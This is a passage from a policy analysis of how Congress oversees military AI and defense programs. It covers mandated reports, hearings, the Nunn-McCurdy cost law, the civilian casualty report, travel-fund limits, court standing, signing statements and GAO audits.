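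His measure counts an infraction as continuing only if an auditor or an editorial writer mentions it again, but a newspaper might drop a subject because a hearing seemed to settle it, even if the agency had changed nothing. Improper payment rates are a better measure in this respect because agencies estimate them from samples of actual payments. However, Ban and Hill studied only one stubborn problem, on which even a willing agency might struggle to make progress. Hearings may work better for problems that an agency can solve by finishing a task it has put off.

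| | Ban and Hill | Feinstein |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of an agency's payments that are improper | Whether a criticism of an agency reappears the next year |
| Effect of hearings | Decline of 0.1 points a year for agencies and 0.17 for programs | 18.5 percent lower chance of recurring |
| Main weakness | The size of the effect depends on the method | Critics may stop mentioning a problem that continues |

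### What this evidence implies for mandated reports

Neither study isolates the effect of a mandated report. Every agency in the improper payments data already had to report, because a 2002 law required programs at risk of large improper payments to estimate them, explain the causes and describe what they were doing about them. Ban and Hill therefore could not compare agencies that had to report with similar agencies that did not. They measured what a hearing adds when Congress already has the figures.

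In Ban and Hill's data, agencies reported their improper payments for almost two decades, and the average rate did not fall. This doesn't prove that reporting had no effect, because the rate might have risen further without it. But it is hard to argue that Congress lacked information, and Ban and Hill doubt that more of it would solve the problem.

The reports did make the hearings more specific. In 2016 a subcommittee chairman, Mark Meadows, told a health department official that he wanted to know what the department would do differently before "we have this same report that comes out" the next year. The yearly report gave him a figure to ask about and a date by which to expect a better one. A yearly list of autonomous weapons could work similarly. If officials waived a weapon's review and the weapon appeared on the list again the next year, a member could ask why they still had not reviewed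 it.

A report will therefore probably have some effect if a committee reads it and questions officials about it in public. The effect will probably be modest, and larger when officials can fix the problem themselves. In interviews with Ban and Hill, committee staff emphasized publicity. One staff director said hearings cause "more shepherding of the issue by senior executives". A classified annex generates much less publicity.

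Feinstein's 18.5 percent drop in recurrence applies to problems that an outsider had already identified and a committee had chosen to pursue, so the same drop can't be assumed for mandated reports. A mandated report comes from the agency itself, which has little reason to identify its own infractions, and it may not lead to a hearing. An unread report could still have an effect. Both studies measure changes after Congress acts, so they would not count an official who dropped a plan to avoid reporting it.

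### Whether divided government produces more reporting

Many political scientists expect Congress to demand more information under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress, because the opposition distrusts the president and gains from exposing mistakes. Research on other kinds of congressional control supports this. Opposition Congresses write more detailed laws, give more authority to officials outside the president's direct control, and hold more oversight hearings.

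Dionne tested whether the same is true of reports. He took a list of nearly 400 requirements that agencies had called outdated or duplicative and traced 319 of them through the law. Congress had created 67 percent of those under divided government. But an opposition party controlled at least one chamber about two-thirds of the time between 1969 and 2010, so the figure is roughly what one would expect if party control made no difference. The sample also includes only reports that agencies disliked.

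Dionne then examined what happened to the requirements after Congress created them. Under divided government, a requirement was about 95 percent less likely to be repealed in any given period, after he accounted for the size of the majority and the length of the bill. Congress was also about 89 percent less likely to strengthen one. Dionne attributes both results to the difficulty of bargaining. An opposition Congress won't end a tedious report as a favor to the president, the president can threaten to veto a bill that makes one more burdensome, and neither side will give up anything important for such a small gain.

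These are very large effects from limited data. The draft's tables include 71 repeals but only 23 cases in which Congress strengthened a requirement. Dionne began with requirements still in force around 2011, so he left out most of those that Congress had repealed earlier. Several general laws ending reports passed under divided government, including those of 1982, 1986, 1995 and 2014. These laws bundled many reports, which may have made a bargain worthwhile when no single report would have.

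Congress has added AI reporting requirements under both divided and unified government. It passed Section 251 in 2023 and Section 1066 in 2024, when Republicans controlled the House and a Democrat was president. It created the duty to report waivers and widened the Section 1066 lists in December 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency. The 2025 changes are the kind of strengthening that Dionne would expect under unified government.

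Divided government returns in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers while President Trump remains in office. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts hearings and subpoenas on AI, which don't need the president's signature. A stronger statutory requirement needs either his signature or enough votes to override a veto. Congress can try to avoid a veto by putting the requirement in the yearly NDAA, because a president who wants the rest of the act may accept a few unwelcome reports. But the president's allies can use the same bill to remove reports. Dionne found that repeal was more likely in long bills, which he attributes to the president's greater leverage over important legislation.

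More hearings would not necessarily mean more influence. Ban and Hill estimated that, at the agency level, hearings under unified government reduced improper payments twice as much as hearings under divided government, though with a large margin of error. They found no such difference at the program level. They leave open whether an opposition party's hearings work better on subjects where it wants to embarrass the president, and AI in weapons is much closer to that kind of subject than improper payments are.

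### How Congress learned of the Anthropic dispute

Members of Congress could follow a 2026 dispute over military AI in the news, because the Defense Department and its supplier Anthropic argued in public statements and then in court. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

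They would not have learned about it from any of the AI reporting requirements. Sections 1066 and 1061 cover decisions about particular weapons, not disagreements over a supplier's terms. The requirements on autonomous weapons do not cover surveillance, and the department had until 2027 to finish even its framework for assessing AI models.

One mandated report did apply to the dispute, because the procurement laws that let the department exclude a supplier as a security risk also require it to notify congressional committees of its decision and summarize the reasons. But the department has to give this notice only after it decides to exclude a supplier, and by then the dispute was already public. The notice could help a committee examine the department's reasons, but it could not have alerted Congress to the original disagreement over how the military might use Claude.

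In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, Anthropic set off a fire alarm. It knew what it had asked for, had a commercial and legal interest in objecting, and could afford to sue. A supplier that accepted the department's terms would have had no reason to say anything, and Congress might never have learned that the question had come up. Even in this case, the public argument was about what the department should be allowed to do with Claude, and Congress did not learn from it whether the department had used the model for either purpose or planned to.

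## What happens when a report is late, missing or alarming

A congressional committee waiting for an overdue report usually has to start with a letter, whereas Anthropic could take its complaint about the Defense Department to court. Any member can send a letter, but officials can ignore it. A hearing puts more pressure on them, but only the chair can schedule one, and the minority party normally cannot issue subpoenas. In August 2026, Senator Jack Reed used his *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* to demand that Secretary Hegseth testify about civilian deaths in Yemen and Iran. Reed was the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, which Republicans controlled, so he could not call the hearing himself.

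Congress generally has to pass a law to do anything stronger. Besides funding limits like the one on the M113 upgrade, it can withhold part of officials' own travel budget, which inconveniences the people responsible without delaying equipment that troops need. It can also require a certification before an action or payment goes ahead, or a review that starts automatically when a number crosses a threshold, even if nobody in Congress has noticed.

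| Consequence | Who must act | What ends or lifts it |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member of Congress | Officials reply, or the member gives up |
| Hearing | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | The chair cancels it or accepts another witness |
| Funding or travel limit | Congress passes it in a law, and the department's budget officials hold back the money | The report arrives, Congress repeals the limit, or an official uses a waiver if the law includes one |
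| Required certification | The official named in the law | The same official signs |
| Automatic review | Officials who measure the trigger, then those who carry out the review | The review ends, sometimes with a certification that lets the program continue |

Sections 251, 1061 and 1066, which cover decisions under Directive 3000.09, include none of the last three consequences. If the Secretary never sent the yearly list of autonomous weapons, the committees would have to write letters, hold a hearing or pass another law.

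### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

The strongest automatic consequence in defense comes from the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, which covers weapons programs whose costs grow too much. The act relies on Selected Acquisition Reports, which the Defense Department must send Congress every year on the cost, schedule and performance of its largest programs. The department must also send a quarterly report on a program if its cost has risen by 15 percent or a major milestone has slipped by six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025).

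The law compares a program's cost per unit with two earlier estimates, its original baseline and its current one.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 percent | 30 percent | Notice to Congress |
| Critical | 25 percent | 50 percent | Notice, a reassessment, and termination unless the Secretary certifies the program |

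The original baseline matters because the department can revise the current one. Suppose a program's unit cost rises by 20 percent three times, and the department sets a new baseline after each increase. No single increase reaches 25 percent, but the unit cost ends up 73 percent above the original baseline, which is a critical breach.

The senior acquisition official in each military service decides whether a program has breached a threshold. The department has 45 days from the end of the quarter to notify Congress. If a program office finds or expects a breach mid-quarter, it must tell that official immediately, and the 45 days start then. After a significant breach, such as the 15 percent growth described in Defense Daily's *B-52 Radar Modernization Program in Significant Nunn-McCurdy Breach*, the program can continue without a certification.

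A critical breach requires much more work. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Breach of critical cost growth threshold*, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause. The Secretary must also consult the department's director of cost assessment and estimate:

- the cost of finishing the program as planned
- the cost of finishing it with reasonable changes to its requirements
- the rough cost of any reasonable alternative
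- how much money other programs would have to give up

The Secretary must then terminate the program unless Congress receives a written certification within 60 days of the due date of the program's Selected Acquisition Report. This reverses the usual default, in which a program continues until someone decides to stop it.

To save the program, the Secretary must certify that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability, and that it is a higher priority than the programs that would lose funding to it. The Secretary must also certify that the program's managers can control its costs and that the cost director has found the new estimates reasonable. The root-cause analysis and supporting documents go to Congress with the certification. If the Secretary ends the program instead, Congress must get an explanation and a plan for meeting the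 military need some other way.

The certification works much like a waiver, since the Secretary can override the termination without a vote in Congress or approval from anyone outside the department. But the Secretary has to make five claims in writing, with reasons that committee staff and auditors can check. One of the five depends on another official, the cost director, who could refuse to call the new estimates reasonable.

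A program can breach the law's cost limits without being badly run. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016), one of the law's measures of unit cost is the total cost of developing a weapon, buying it and building its facilities, divided by the number of units. A program that spends $4 billion on development and $6 billion on 100 aircraft has a unit cost of $100 million. If Congress or the department cuts the order to 60 at the same price per aircraft, the total falls to $7.6 billion, but the unit cost rises to about $127 million, which is a critical breach. More than half the breaches between 2012 and 2021 occurred after production began, and the Congressional Research Service traces some of them directly to smaller orders.

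### The Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is the Air Force's planned replacement for the Minuteman III, the 50-year-old missile that carries the land-based part of the US nuclear arsenal. Its cost growth caused a critical breach in 2024. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts the growth at 81 percent, more than three times the 25 percent threshold. The Secretary of Defense certified the program anyway, so it continued.

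The department then began to restructure Sentinel. The first flight is now expected in March 2028, four years later than originally planned, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the military will have to keep the Minuteman missiles in service for longer. In June 2025 GAO reported that the estimated costs of 30 major programs had risen by $49.3 billion since its previous yearly review, with Sentinel accounting for more than $36 billion of the increase. A year later, GAO found that the restructuring was unfinished and that the program still had serious cost, schedule and design problems, according to Defense Daily.

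The threat to end the program would have been credible only if the Secretary had been willing to leave the Minuteman without a replacement. No recent Secretary has wanted to do that, and a nuclear weapon easily meets the certification tests on national security and priority. The breach did force the department to produce a new estimate and defend it to Congress on a deadline. It is harder to say whether the law caused the restructuring, because the Air Force would have had to ask Congress for tens of billions of dollars more anyway.

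### How often a breach ends a program

According to POGO, the Congressional Research Service counted 37 major programs with significant or critical breaches between 2007 and 2016, and only four of them were terminated through the Nunn-McCurdy process. Critics conclude that the Defense Department routinely waives termination. POGO also objects that, under the law, Congress hears about cost growth only after it has happened.

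The law ended four of the 37 programs, but only programs with critical breaches, not significant ones, could have been terminated. In the ten years from 2012, half of the 24 breaches were critical. If the same was true of the 37 programs, the law ended about one in five of those it could have. This rough estimate suggests that the threat of termination is real for some programs. It seems weakest for the largest ones, where the military has the most to lose from canceling.

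Defenders of the law reply that programs change even when they survive. When the department recertified the F-35 fighter in 2010, its price had grown to more than $328 billion and the department was already carrying out a major restructuring, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The same round of certifications saved the Navy's DDG-1000 destroyer and an upgrade to the Apache helicopter. Even so, POGO reports that the F-35 still has cost overruns, extreme delays and missed performance targets.

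Program managers may also act earlier to avoid a breach. The department averaged about 5.7 breaches a year over the 13 years from 1997, but only 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012. Congress had strengthened the law in 2009 by requiring a root-cause analysis and a written certification after a critical breach. The fall would make sense if managers began fixing problems, or at least setting more realistic baselines, before their programs reached the thresholds.

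But the fall may have other causes. Since 2016 the department has been able to buy weapons through faster procedures that the law does not cover, and in 2025 it planned to spend $44.5 billion on 20 of the most expensive programs using them. A manager who expects a breach might also prefer one of these procedures from the start. The department's explanations to Congress also vary a lot. The Congressional Research Service found that in some the department gave technical detail, while in others it said only that the breach was due to cost growth, which Congress already knew.

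The evidence therefore suggests that automatic consequences have a limited effect. The presumption of termination rarely ends a program, but it requires a senior official to reconsider the program and sign the decision by a fixed date. That is more than most mandated reports achieve, and it happens even when no member of Congress is interested.

### What the fiscal 2026 act changed

The fiscal 2026 NDAA did not change the percentages but reduced the number of programs they apply to. According to PolicyRisk's *Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, the law now covers programs expected to cost more than $1 billion for research or $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 dollars. The previous limits were about $525 million and $3.1 billion in 2020 dollars, and inflation explains only part of the increase.

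The act also excludes programs that the department buys through its special software procedure. Programs using the rapid prototyping and fielding procedures were already exempt. The Secretary can designate a smaller program as a major one, but not if it uses one of these procedures. If the department buys an AI targeting tool through one of them, the price could double without the department having to notify Congress under Nunn-McCurdy, however large the contract.

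Congress also made the certification slightly simpler. Before reassessing a program, the Secretary no longer has to consult the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers who decide what capabilities the military needs. The Secretary now has to compare alternatives only against "acceptable capability", a looser standard than the previous "joint military requirement". This could make a cheaper alternative easier to accept, but it could also give a Secretary who wants to keep a program more freedom to decide what counts as acceptable.

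Congress also gave up information about what weapons cost after purchase. Operating and supporting a weapon accounts for about 70 percent of its lifetime cost. The act ended a requirement that the department report growth in these costs in yearly reviews, according to GAO.

### The yearly civilian casualty report

Section 1057 of the fiscal 2018 NDAA requires the Secretary of Defense to report by May 1 each year on civilians killed and injured in US military operations. Nothing happens automatically if the report is late or its numbers are alarming.

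The Defense Department's report on civilian casualties in 2025 reached Congress on August 10, 2026, more than three months late, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). The department, which now also uses the name Department of War, estimated in its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* that its operations had killed 153 civilians and injured 243, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April 2025. The previous year's report had acknowledged two deaths and two injuries, according to The Dallas Express.

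When deaths rose from 2 to 153, no one had to conduct a review. By contrast, the Secretary would have had to explain a 25 percent increase in a missile program's costs and justify continuing the program.

The department estimated that the report cost about $2,450 to produce, nearly all of it for labor, although such estimates leave out much of the work of review and delivery. The estimate on the cover is dated April 4, 2025, two days before the first of the three strikes, so staff may have reused an old cover. The report also gives inconsistent casualty figures for the April 28 strike near Saada. The table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text reverses those numbers. The department's total of 153 deaths is correct only if the table is right. With the figures in the text, the total would be 132.

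The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026) reports that the Yemen Data Project, which tracks air strikes in Yemen, counted more casualties than the department did in the same campaign, with at least 238 civilians killed and 467 injured. The gap may narrow, because US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was still assessing 15 other incidents. The department counts casualties only when it judges that US forces more likely than not caused them. Its investigators did not visit the sites or interview witnesses in any of the three cases.

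The larger disagreement is about who counts as a civilian. From September 2025 the military attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it said were carrying drugs, killing more than 120 people that year, according to The Intercept. The department reported no civilian casualties from these strikes. Its count excludes people who lose civilian protection by taking part in hostilities, and the administration describes the people on the boats as "narcoterrorists". The Intercept reports that a senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. As with the data-mining reports, a reader who sees only the total would not know how much the definition excluded.

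The duty to report has produced some disclosures. In 2025, Central Command gave no figures for the Yemen strikes while it was still assessing them, but the August report did. The department also has to update earlier reports. After civil society groups sent information about a 2018 air strike in Somalia, US Africa Command reexamined the case and concluded that the strike had killed a teenage boy as well as the woman and child whose deaths it had already acknowledged.

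The department cut back its efforts to protect civilians despite the reporting duty. In May 2026 its inspector general found that officials had stopped funding the data platform for tracking civilian harm, stopped convening the steering committee and lost many of the staff, according to The Intercept (2026). The department's center for civilian protection had shrunk from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. A spokesman told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the department was reviewing the program and remained committed to minimizing civilian harm and meeting its legal duties.

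These cuts also make the reports worse. One official told The Intercept that Central Command's team for civilian harm had gone from ten people to one, who would have to finish the Yemen cases before starting on hundreds from the 2026 war with Iran. A department can lower the numbers it has to report to Congress by employing fewer people to look for civilian harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers complained about the cuts in a July letter to Hegseth, but the letter did not oblige him to restore the jobs.

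### Whether travel limits bring in overdue material

In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress limited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office to 75 percent of its travel money until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of the boat strikes, according to the clause The Independent quotes. The act also required the orders behind the strikes, according to NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos*, and a report on what the military had learned from the war in Ukraine, according to the Washington Examiner's *NDAA requires Hegseth to submit ‘unedited video’ of boat strikes*.

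In December 2025 the department was still considering whether releasing the video would reveal classified information, according to PBS News' *Hegseth tells congressional leaders he is weighing release of boat strike video*. Hegseth showed members of the two committees footage of one disputed attack, in which US forces struck survivors, but did not release it publicly.

Six months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee again asked for unedited video of the strikes. Its fiscal 2027 bill would limit Hegseth's office to 25 percent of its travel money until the committee received the footage and other material that lawmakers describe as overdue, according to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*. The repeated request suggests that the department had not handed over all the video, but the strikes had continued, so the committee may have wanted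 only the newer footage. There is no public sign that the department has handed it over since. The bill also asks for a report on support to Ukraine that the previous year's act required. This may not be the report on lessons from the war, so the request does not show whether that report arrived.

If the first limit had little effect, its timing may explain why. If the office spent its travel money at an even rate, 75 percent of it would last until the end of June, nine months into the fiscal year, and Hegseth would hardly have noticed the limit before then. This money is also generally available for only one fiscal year, so after September 30 the office could no longer spend the withheld quarter on new trips, and Congress would lose its leverage unless it passed another limit. A cap of 25 percent would be much tighter, because at an even rate the money would run out at the end of December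 2026, about when Congress hopes to pass the bill.

The new list is also longer. It includes the investigations of the three Yemen strikes and of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 165 people on February 28, 2026. It also covers an unredacted investigation of the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and the department's procedures for notifying Congress about sensitive operations. The August casualty report gave figures for the Yemen strikes but did not include the investigations. Reed complained that month that the department still had not submitted its account of the Minab strike.

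A proposed amendment to the House bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would require the department's chief financial officer to tell Congress every 30 days how much of the travel money was left. The committees would need this second mandated report to enforce the first, because without it they might not know whether the office was keeping to the limit.

Other sections of the Senate bill apply the same idea more narrowly. According to the bill's table of contents, one would limit the Air Force Secretary's travel until Congress received a briefing on a laboratory project. Another would withhold funds until the department reported on its software-buying procedure and revised it. The second is a better design than most funding limits because a report alone would not release the money. It could also affect military AI directly, since the department can use this procedure to buy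 AI tools.

Committees sometimes reject these limits. One amendment would have restricted travel until Congress received a report on how the Iran war had affected military readiness. It failed 13 to 14, but some senators may have voted against it because it would also have barred money for operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them.

### Why courts seldom help

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means showing a concrete injury of its own that the defendant caused and a court order could fix. A missing report rarely injures anyone in this sense.

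Individual members of Congress have the most obvious interest, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) made it hard for them to sue. Six members had challenged a law that let the president cancel individual spending items. The court held that losing political power that belonged to their office was not a personal injury. A member who sued because a report had not reached a committee would probably lose for the same reason.

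A whole chamber, or a committee acting with its approval, has a better case for standing to sue. In 2020 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the House Judiciary Committee had standing to enforce a subpoena against Donald McGahn, a former White House lawyer. But a chamber will authorize a lawsuit only if its majority wants one, and lawsuits are slow. McGahn testified in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena. By then, the president he had worked for had left office.

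Outsiders have even less chance of getting a court to review a report. In *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998), officials from Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands argued that the federal government's reports to Congress on the cost of immigration to their islands were inadequate. Better reports might have persuaded Congress to compensate the islands. A federal appeals court refused to review the reports because they had no legal effect of their own. Even a better report would not necessarily have brought the islands any money, since Congress could have read it and done nothing.

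Outsiders do have standing when a law gives them their own right to information. Anyone whose request under the Freedom of Information Act is refused can sue, which is how Hathaway and colleagues got the State Department's cover memos. A group that wanted the first Section 1066 report could request it under the same Act and sue if refused, but it could not rely on Section 1066 itself, which entitles only four committees to the report. The government could also withhold anything properly classified.

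As of 2005, no court had ruled on whether a particular reporting requirement was constitutional, according to Pray's *Congressional Reporting Requirements*. Pray thought courts would probably be willing to hear such a case, but noted that they have no formal way to make a president write a report. He expected Congress and the executive branch to bargain first. An agency can ask the president to veto a bill, and Congress can threaten the agency's funding.

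### How presidents object to reporting requirements

Presidents often sign a bill while stating that they will not carry out parts of it as written. Trump's *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) lists 25 provisions that he said would require him to give Congress legally privileged information, such as internal deliberations and national security secrets. He said he would apply them in line with his constitutional authority to withhold such information.

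Trump also objected to sections that require a report or certification before certain military or diplomatic actions, including troop withdrawals that would leave fewer than a set number in place. He read them as applying only when advance notice is "feasible" and consistent with his powers as commander in chief. He raised similar concerns about two funding limits. One withholds money from the office of the Secretary of the Air Force until Congress receives a notification.

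The usual reply is that Congress needs facts to make laws and set budgets. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for congressional investigations in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), and later cases allow Congress to inquire into any subject on which it could legislate or spend money. Congress cannot inquire into matters that belong exclusively to another branch, but Pray found that lawyers generally regard reporting requirements as constitutional. He cites opinions by executive branch lawyers from 1820 and 1996.

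This reply is strong for most of the AI requirements. Congress pays for autonomous weapons and has the constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, so it has an obvious use for a list of approved weapons or a notice that officials waived a review. These reports also come after the decision, so they do not delay military operations. A duty to notify Congress before using a particular weapon in battle would be easier to challenge, because it would come closer to interfering with the president's command of the military.

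A signing statement does not repeal anything, and Trump's does not name Sections 1061, 1533 or 1535, the act's main AI reporting provisions. But his lists follow the word "including", so he could still object to those sections later. An objection can affect a report even if it never reaches a court, because officials may leave out whatever they think the president would want to protect, and the committees may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

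Trump objected separately to Section 1622, which requires the administration to tell Congress about sensitive programs and operations that "become compromised or fail". The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses in military AI would record similar information. If Congress creates the repository and asks to see its contents, a president could make the same objection.

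## What independent audits add to an agency's own reports

Congress can have GAO audit the Defense Department's AI programs, so it does not have to rely on the department's own account. GAO carries out audits that Congress orders by law and audits ordered in committee reports. The four audits of military AI discussed here were ordered in committee reports.

### How an audit works

At the start of an audit, the department names an official as GAO's main contact, and the two sides hold an opening meeting. The auditors then gather documents, interview officials and sometimes run a survey. Before sending the department a draft, they usually hold a closing meeting to check the key facts and discuss possible recommendations.

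The department normally has 30 days to comment on GAO's draft. If the draft may contain classified or other sensitive information, officials also review it and tell GAO what it cannot publish. GAO then issues the audit and publicly tracks what the department does about each recommendation.

Federal law entitles GAO to the department's records within "a reasonable time". If officials take too long, the head of GAO can send the Secretary of Defense a formal written request, which starts a 20-day deadline for a response, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025).

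The main difference between an audit and a mandated report is that GAO, rather than the department, decides what an audit says. The department can still correct GAO's facts and dispute its conclusions. GAO also chooses whom to interview, so it can compare the account of the office in charge of a program with the experience of other offices. If GAO audited the yearly lists of autonomous weapons under Section 1066, it could ask for the files on weapons that officials had left off them.

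### The October 2026 audit of responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and processes for applying the department's ethical principles. The CDAO leads the work, and the military services and defense agencies do much of it. In response to a request in a 2024 Senate report, GAO reviewed how the department was carrying out and overseeing its guidance. GAO published its findings on October 14, 2026.

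In April 2026 the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit. The other 35 make up 55 percent of the total, but they may represent much less than 55 percent of the work. One of the first tasks the department completed was to have each component designate or hire a responsible AI lead, which is much easier than changing how engineers build and test a system.

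The CDAO's office also had few people to do the rest. A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, as *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reported. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The CDAO had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the department moved the position under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

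The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. For example, the Air Force had trouble finding out what other components were doing while it was setting up its own AI oversight.

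The council has started meeting again, but it has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that the council could lapse again. In the 2022 plan, the Department of Defense had already told the council to adopt a charter. Four years later, GAO recommended one, and the department agreed.

CDAO officials also told GAO that components had reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. The officials were still collecting information and thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Civilian agencies listed more than 3,600 uses for 2025, although agencies may divide their systems into uses differently. Congress can't use the 378 figure to measure how widely the military relies on AI without knowing how many uses are missing from it.

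### The survey of ten AI uses

GAO also surveyed ten components, including the Army, Cyber Command and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, between June 12 and August 14, 2025. Each answered questions about one use of AI. The uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision.

Seven components said they would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether they would. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI. The Marine Corps said it could not use the department's responsible AI tools in the classified environment, and the Air Force said its suppliers disclosed too little about their proprietary models.

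GAO acknowledged that ten cases cannot show how common these problems are among the other 368 or more. The survey also relies on officials to describe their own systems, which is one of the weaknesses of a mandated report. Favorable answers need more checking than unfavorable ones, because an official has an obvious reason to claim that a system will be monitored but little reason to invent a gap in its monitoring.

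### What mandated reports would have shown

None of the main AI reporting requirements would have given Congress these findings by October 2026.

| GAO's finding | GAO's source | Would a mandated report have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 of 64 lines of effort unfinished | CDAO records | No. The 2022 plan calls for progress reports only within the department |
| Three of ten posts filled | CDAO officials | No. Section 1533 requires briefings on AI assessment milestones, not on staffing |
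| Council stopped meeting for months | CDAO officials and four components | No |
| 378 reported AI uses | CDAO officials | No. The public inventory rules exempt the department, and Section 1066 covers only autonomous weapons |
| Gaps in monitoring and risk assessment | Survey of ten components | Not yet. Section 1533 requires assessments of major systems by January 2028 |

Congress may have received some of this information in another way. When GAO audited the department's AI strategy in 2022, officials were building an inventory meant to give Congress a complete list of AI activities, but at that point it left out classified ones.

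The first four findings came largely from the CDAO's own records and staff, so Congress could have learned them from a short yearly report if it had asked for the right numbers. Congress would have been less likely to learn that the Air Force and others had struggled while the council wasn't meeting, because the office that let the council lapse would have written the report and might have said only that meetings resumed in August 2025.

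The lapse probably weakened reporting inside the department too. Under the 2022 plan, each component's responsible AI lead was supposed to report progress and obstacles to the council, which could pass them up to the Deputy Secretary. For most of a year, there were no council meetings where the leads could do this.

### The weapons-testing office

GAO finished an audit of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the department's independent weapons-testing office, while the department's own report on the same subject was overdue. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian staff from 126 to 30. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), congressional appropriators gave the office 60 days from the enactment of a 2026 spending law to report how the reorganization had affected testing,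 but it had not done so by May 2026.

That same month, GAO briefed the defense committees on the early findings of its own audit, which it published on June 30 as *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The auditors had started in January, so Congress got an independent account within about five months.

GAO found that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts under the rapid prototyping and fielding procedures. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The office's staff warned that the military services could use the fast procedures to avoid tests the law normally requires. An AI weapon bought this way could therefore avoid independent testing as well as the Nunn-McCurdy cost reviews.

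The office's full list of programs also shrank, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so not all of the drop is a loss of oversight. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it did not identify any that had.

The reorganization also closed the unit that handled emerging technologies, although the office created new units for cyber and space. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would rely on the same office to check autonomous weapons. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it suggested that Congress consider adding the fast-track efforts to the office's legal mandate. At least one legislator used the audit, citing it in a letter released in August (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

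### How the department can slow an audit

GAO usually gets the records it needs. It had 741 audits of the Department of Defense (DoD) finished or under way between October 2021 and August 2024, and it named only five in which it had significant trouble getting information. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined three of the five and found that the department had taken 10 to 23 months to provide highly sensitive records on nuclear forces, the department's law-of-war policies, and new Army and Marine Corps units. GAO did not send the Secretary of Defense a formal request in any of the three. It may have wanted to keep officials cooperative, since it audits the department so often.

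Audits of AI weapons are more likely than most to need sensitive records. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy gives final approval for GAO to see operation plans, and the Under Secretary also takes part in both senior reviews of autonomous weapons. If GAO audited those reviews, it might therefore need help from an office whose decisions it was examining. The inspector general recommended that the Under Secretary set out clear steps for handling sensitive requests, but got no reply before publishing the audit in August 2025.

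The department can also delay an audit after GAO has written it. Congress required GAO to report every six months for two years on how promptly the department returned drafts. The fourth and last of these reviews (GAO 2025) covered May to November 2024.

| Type of response | Number | Average time | Share later than 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 82 | 42 days | 55 percent |
| Sensitivity reviews | 33 | 54 days | 88 percent |
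| Security reviews | 6 | 74 days | 67 percent |

Sensitivity reviews look for information that is unclassified but still restricted, and security reviews look for classified information. The average for security reviews is based on only six cases, one of which took 182 days. Without that case, the average would be about 52 days.

The trend in comments is more reliable because there were many more of them. The average time to provide them rose from 34 days in the first review period to 42 in the fourth, even though GAO was regularly reporting the delays to Congress. Publicity had seemed to work better on a simpler task. When GAO tracked how promptly the department arranged opening meetings, the share arranged late fell from 29 to 11 percent over four periods. An audit liaison can schedule a meeting with little help, but senior leaders must approve comments, and the department named their reviews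 as the biggest cause of delay.

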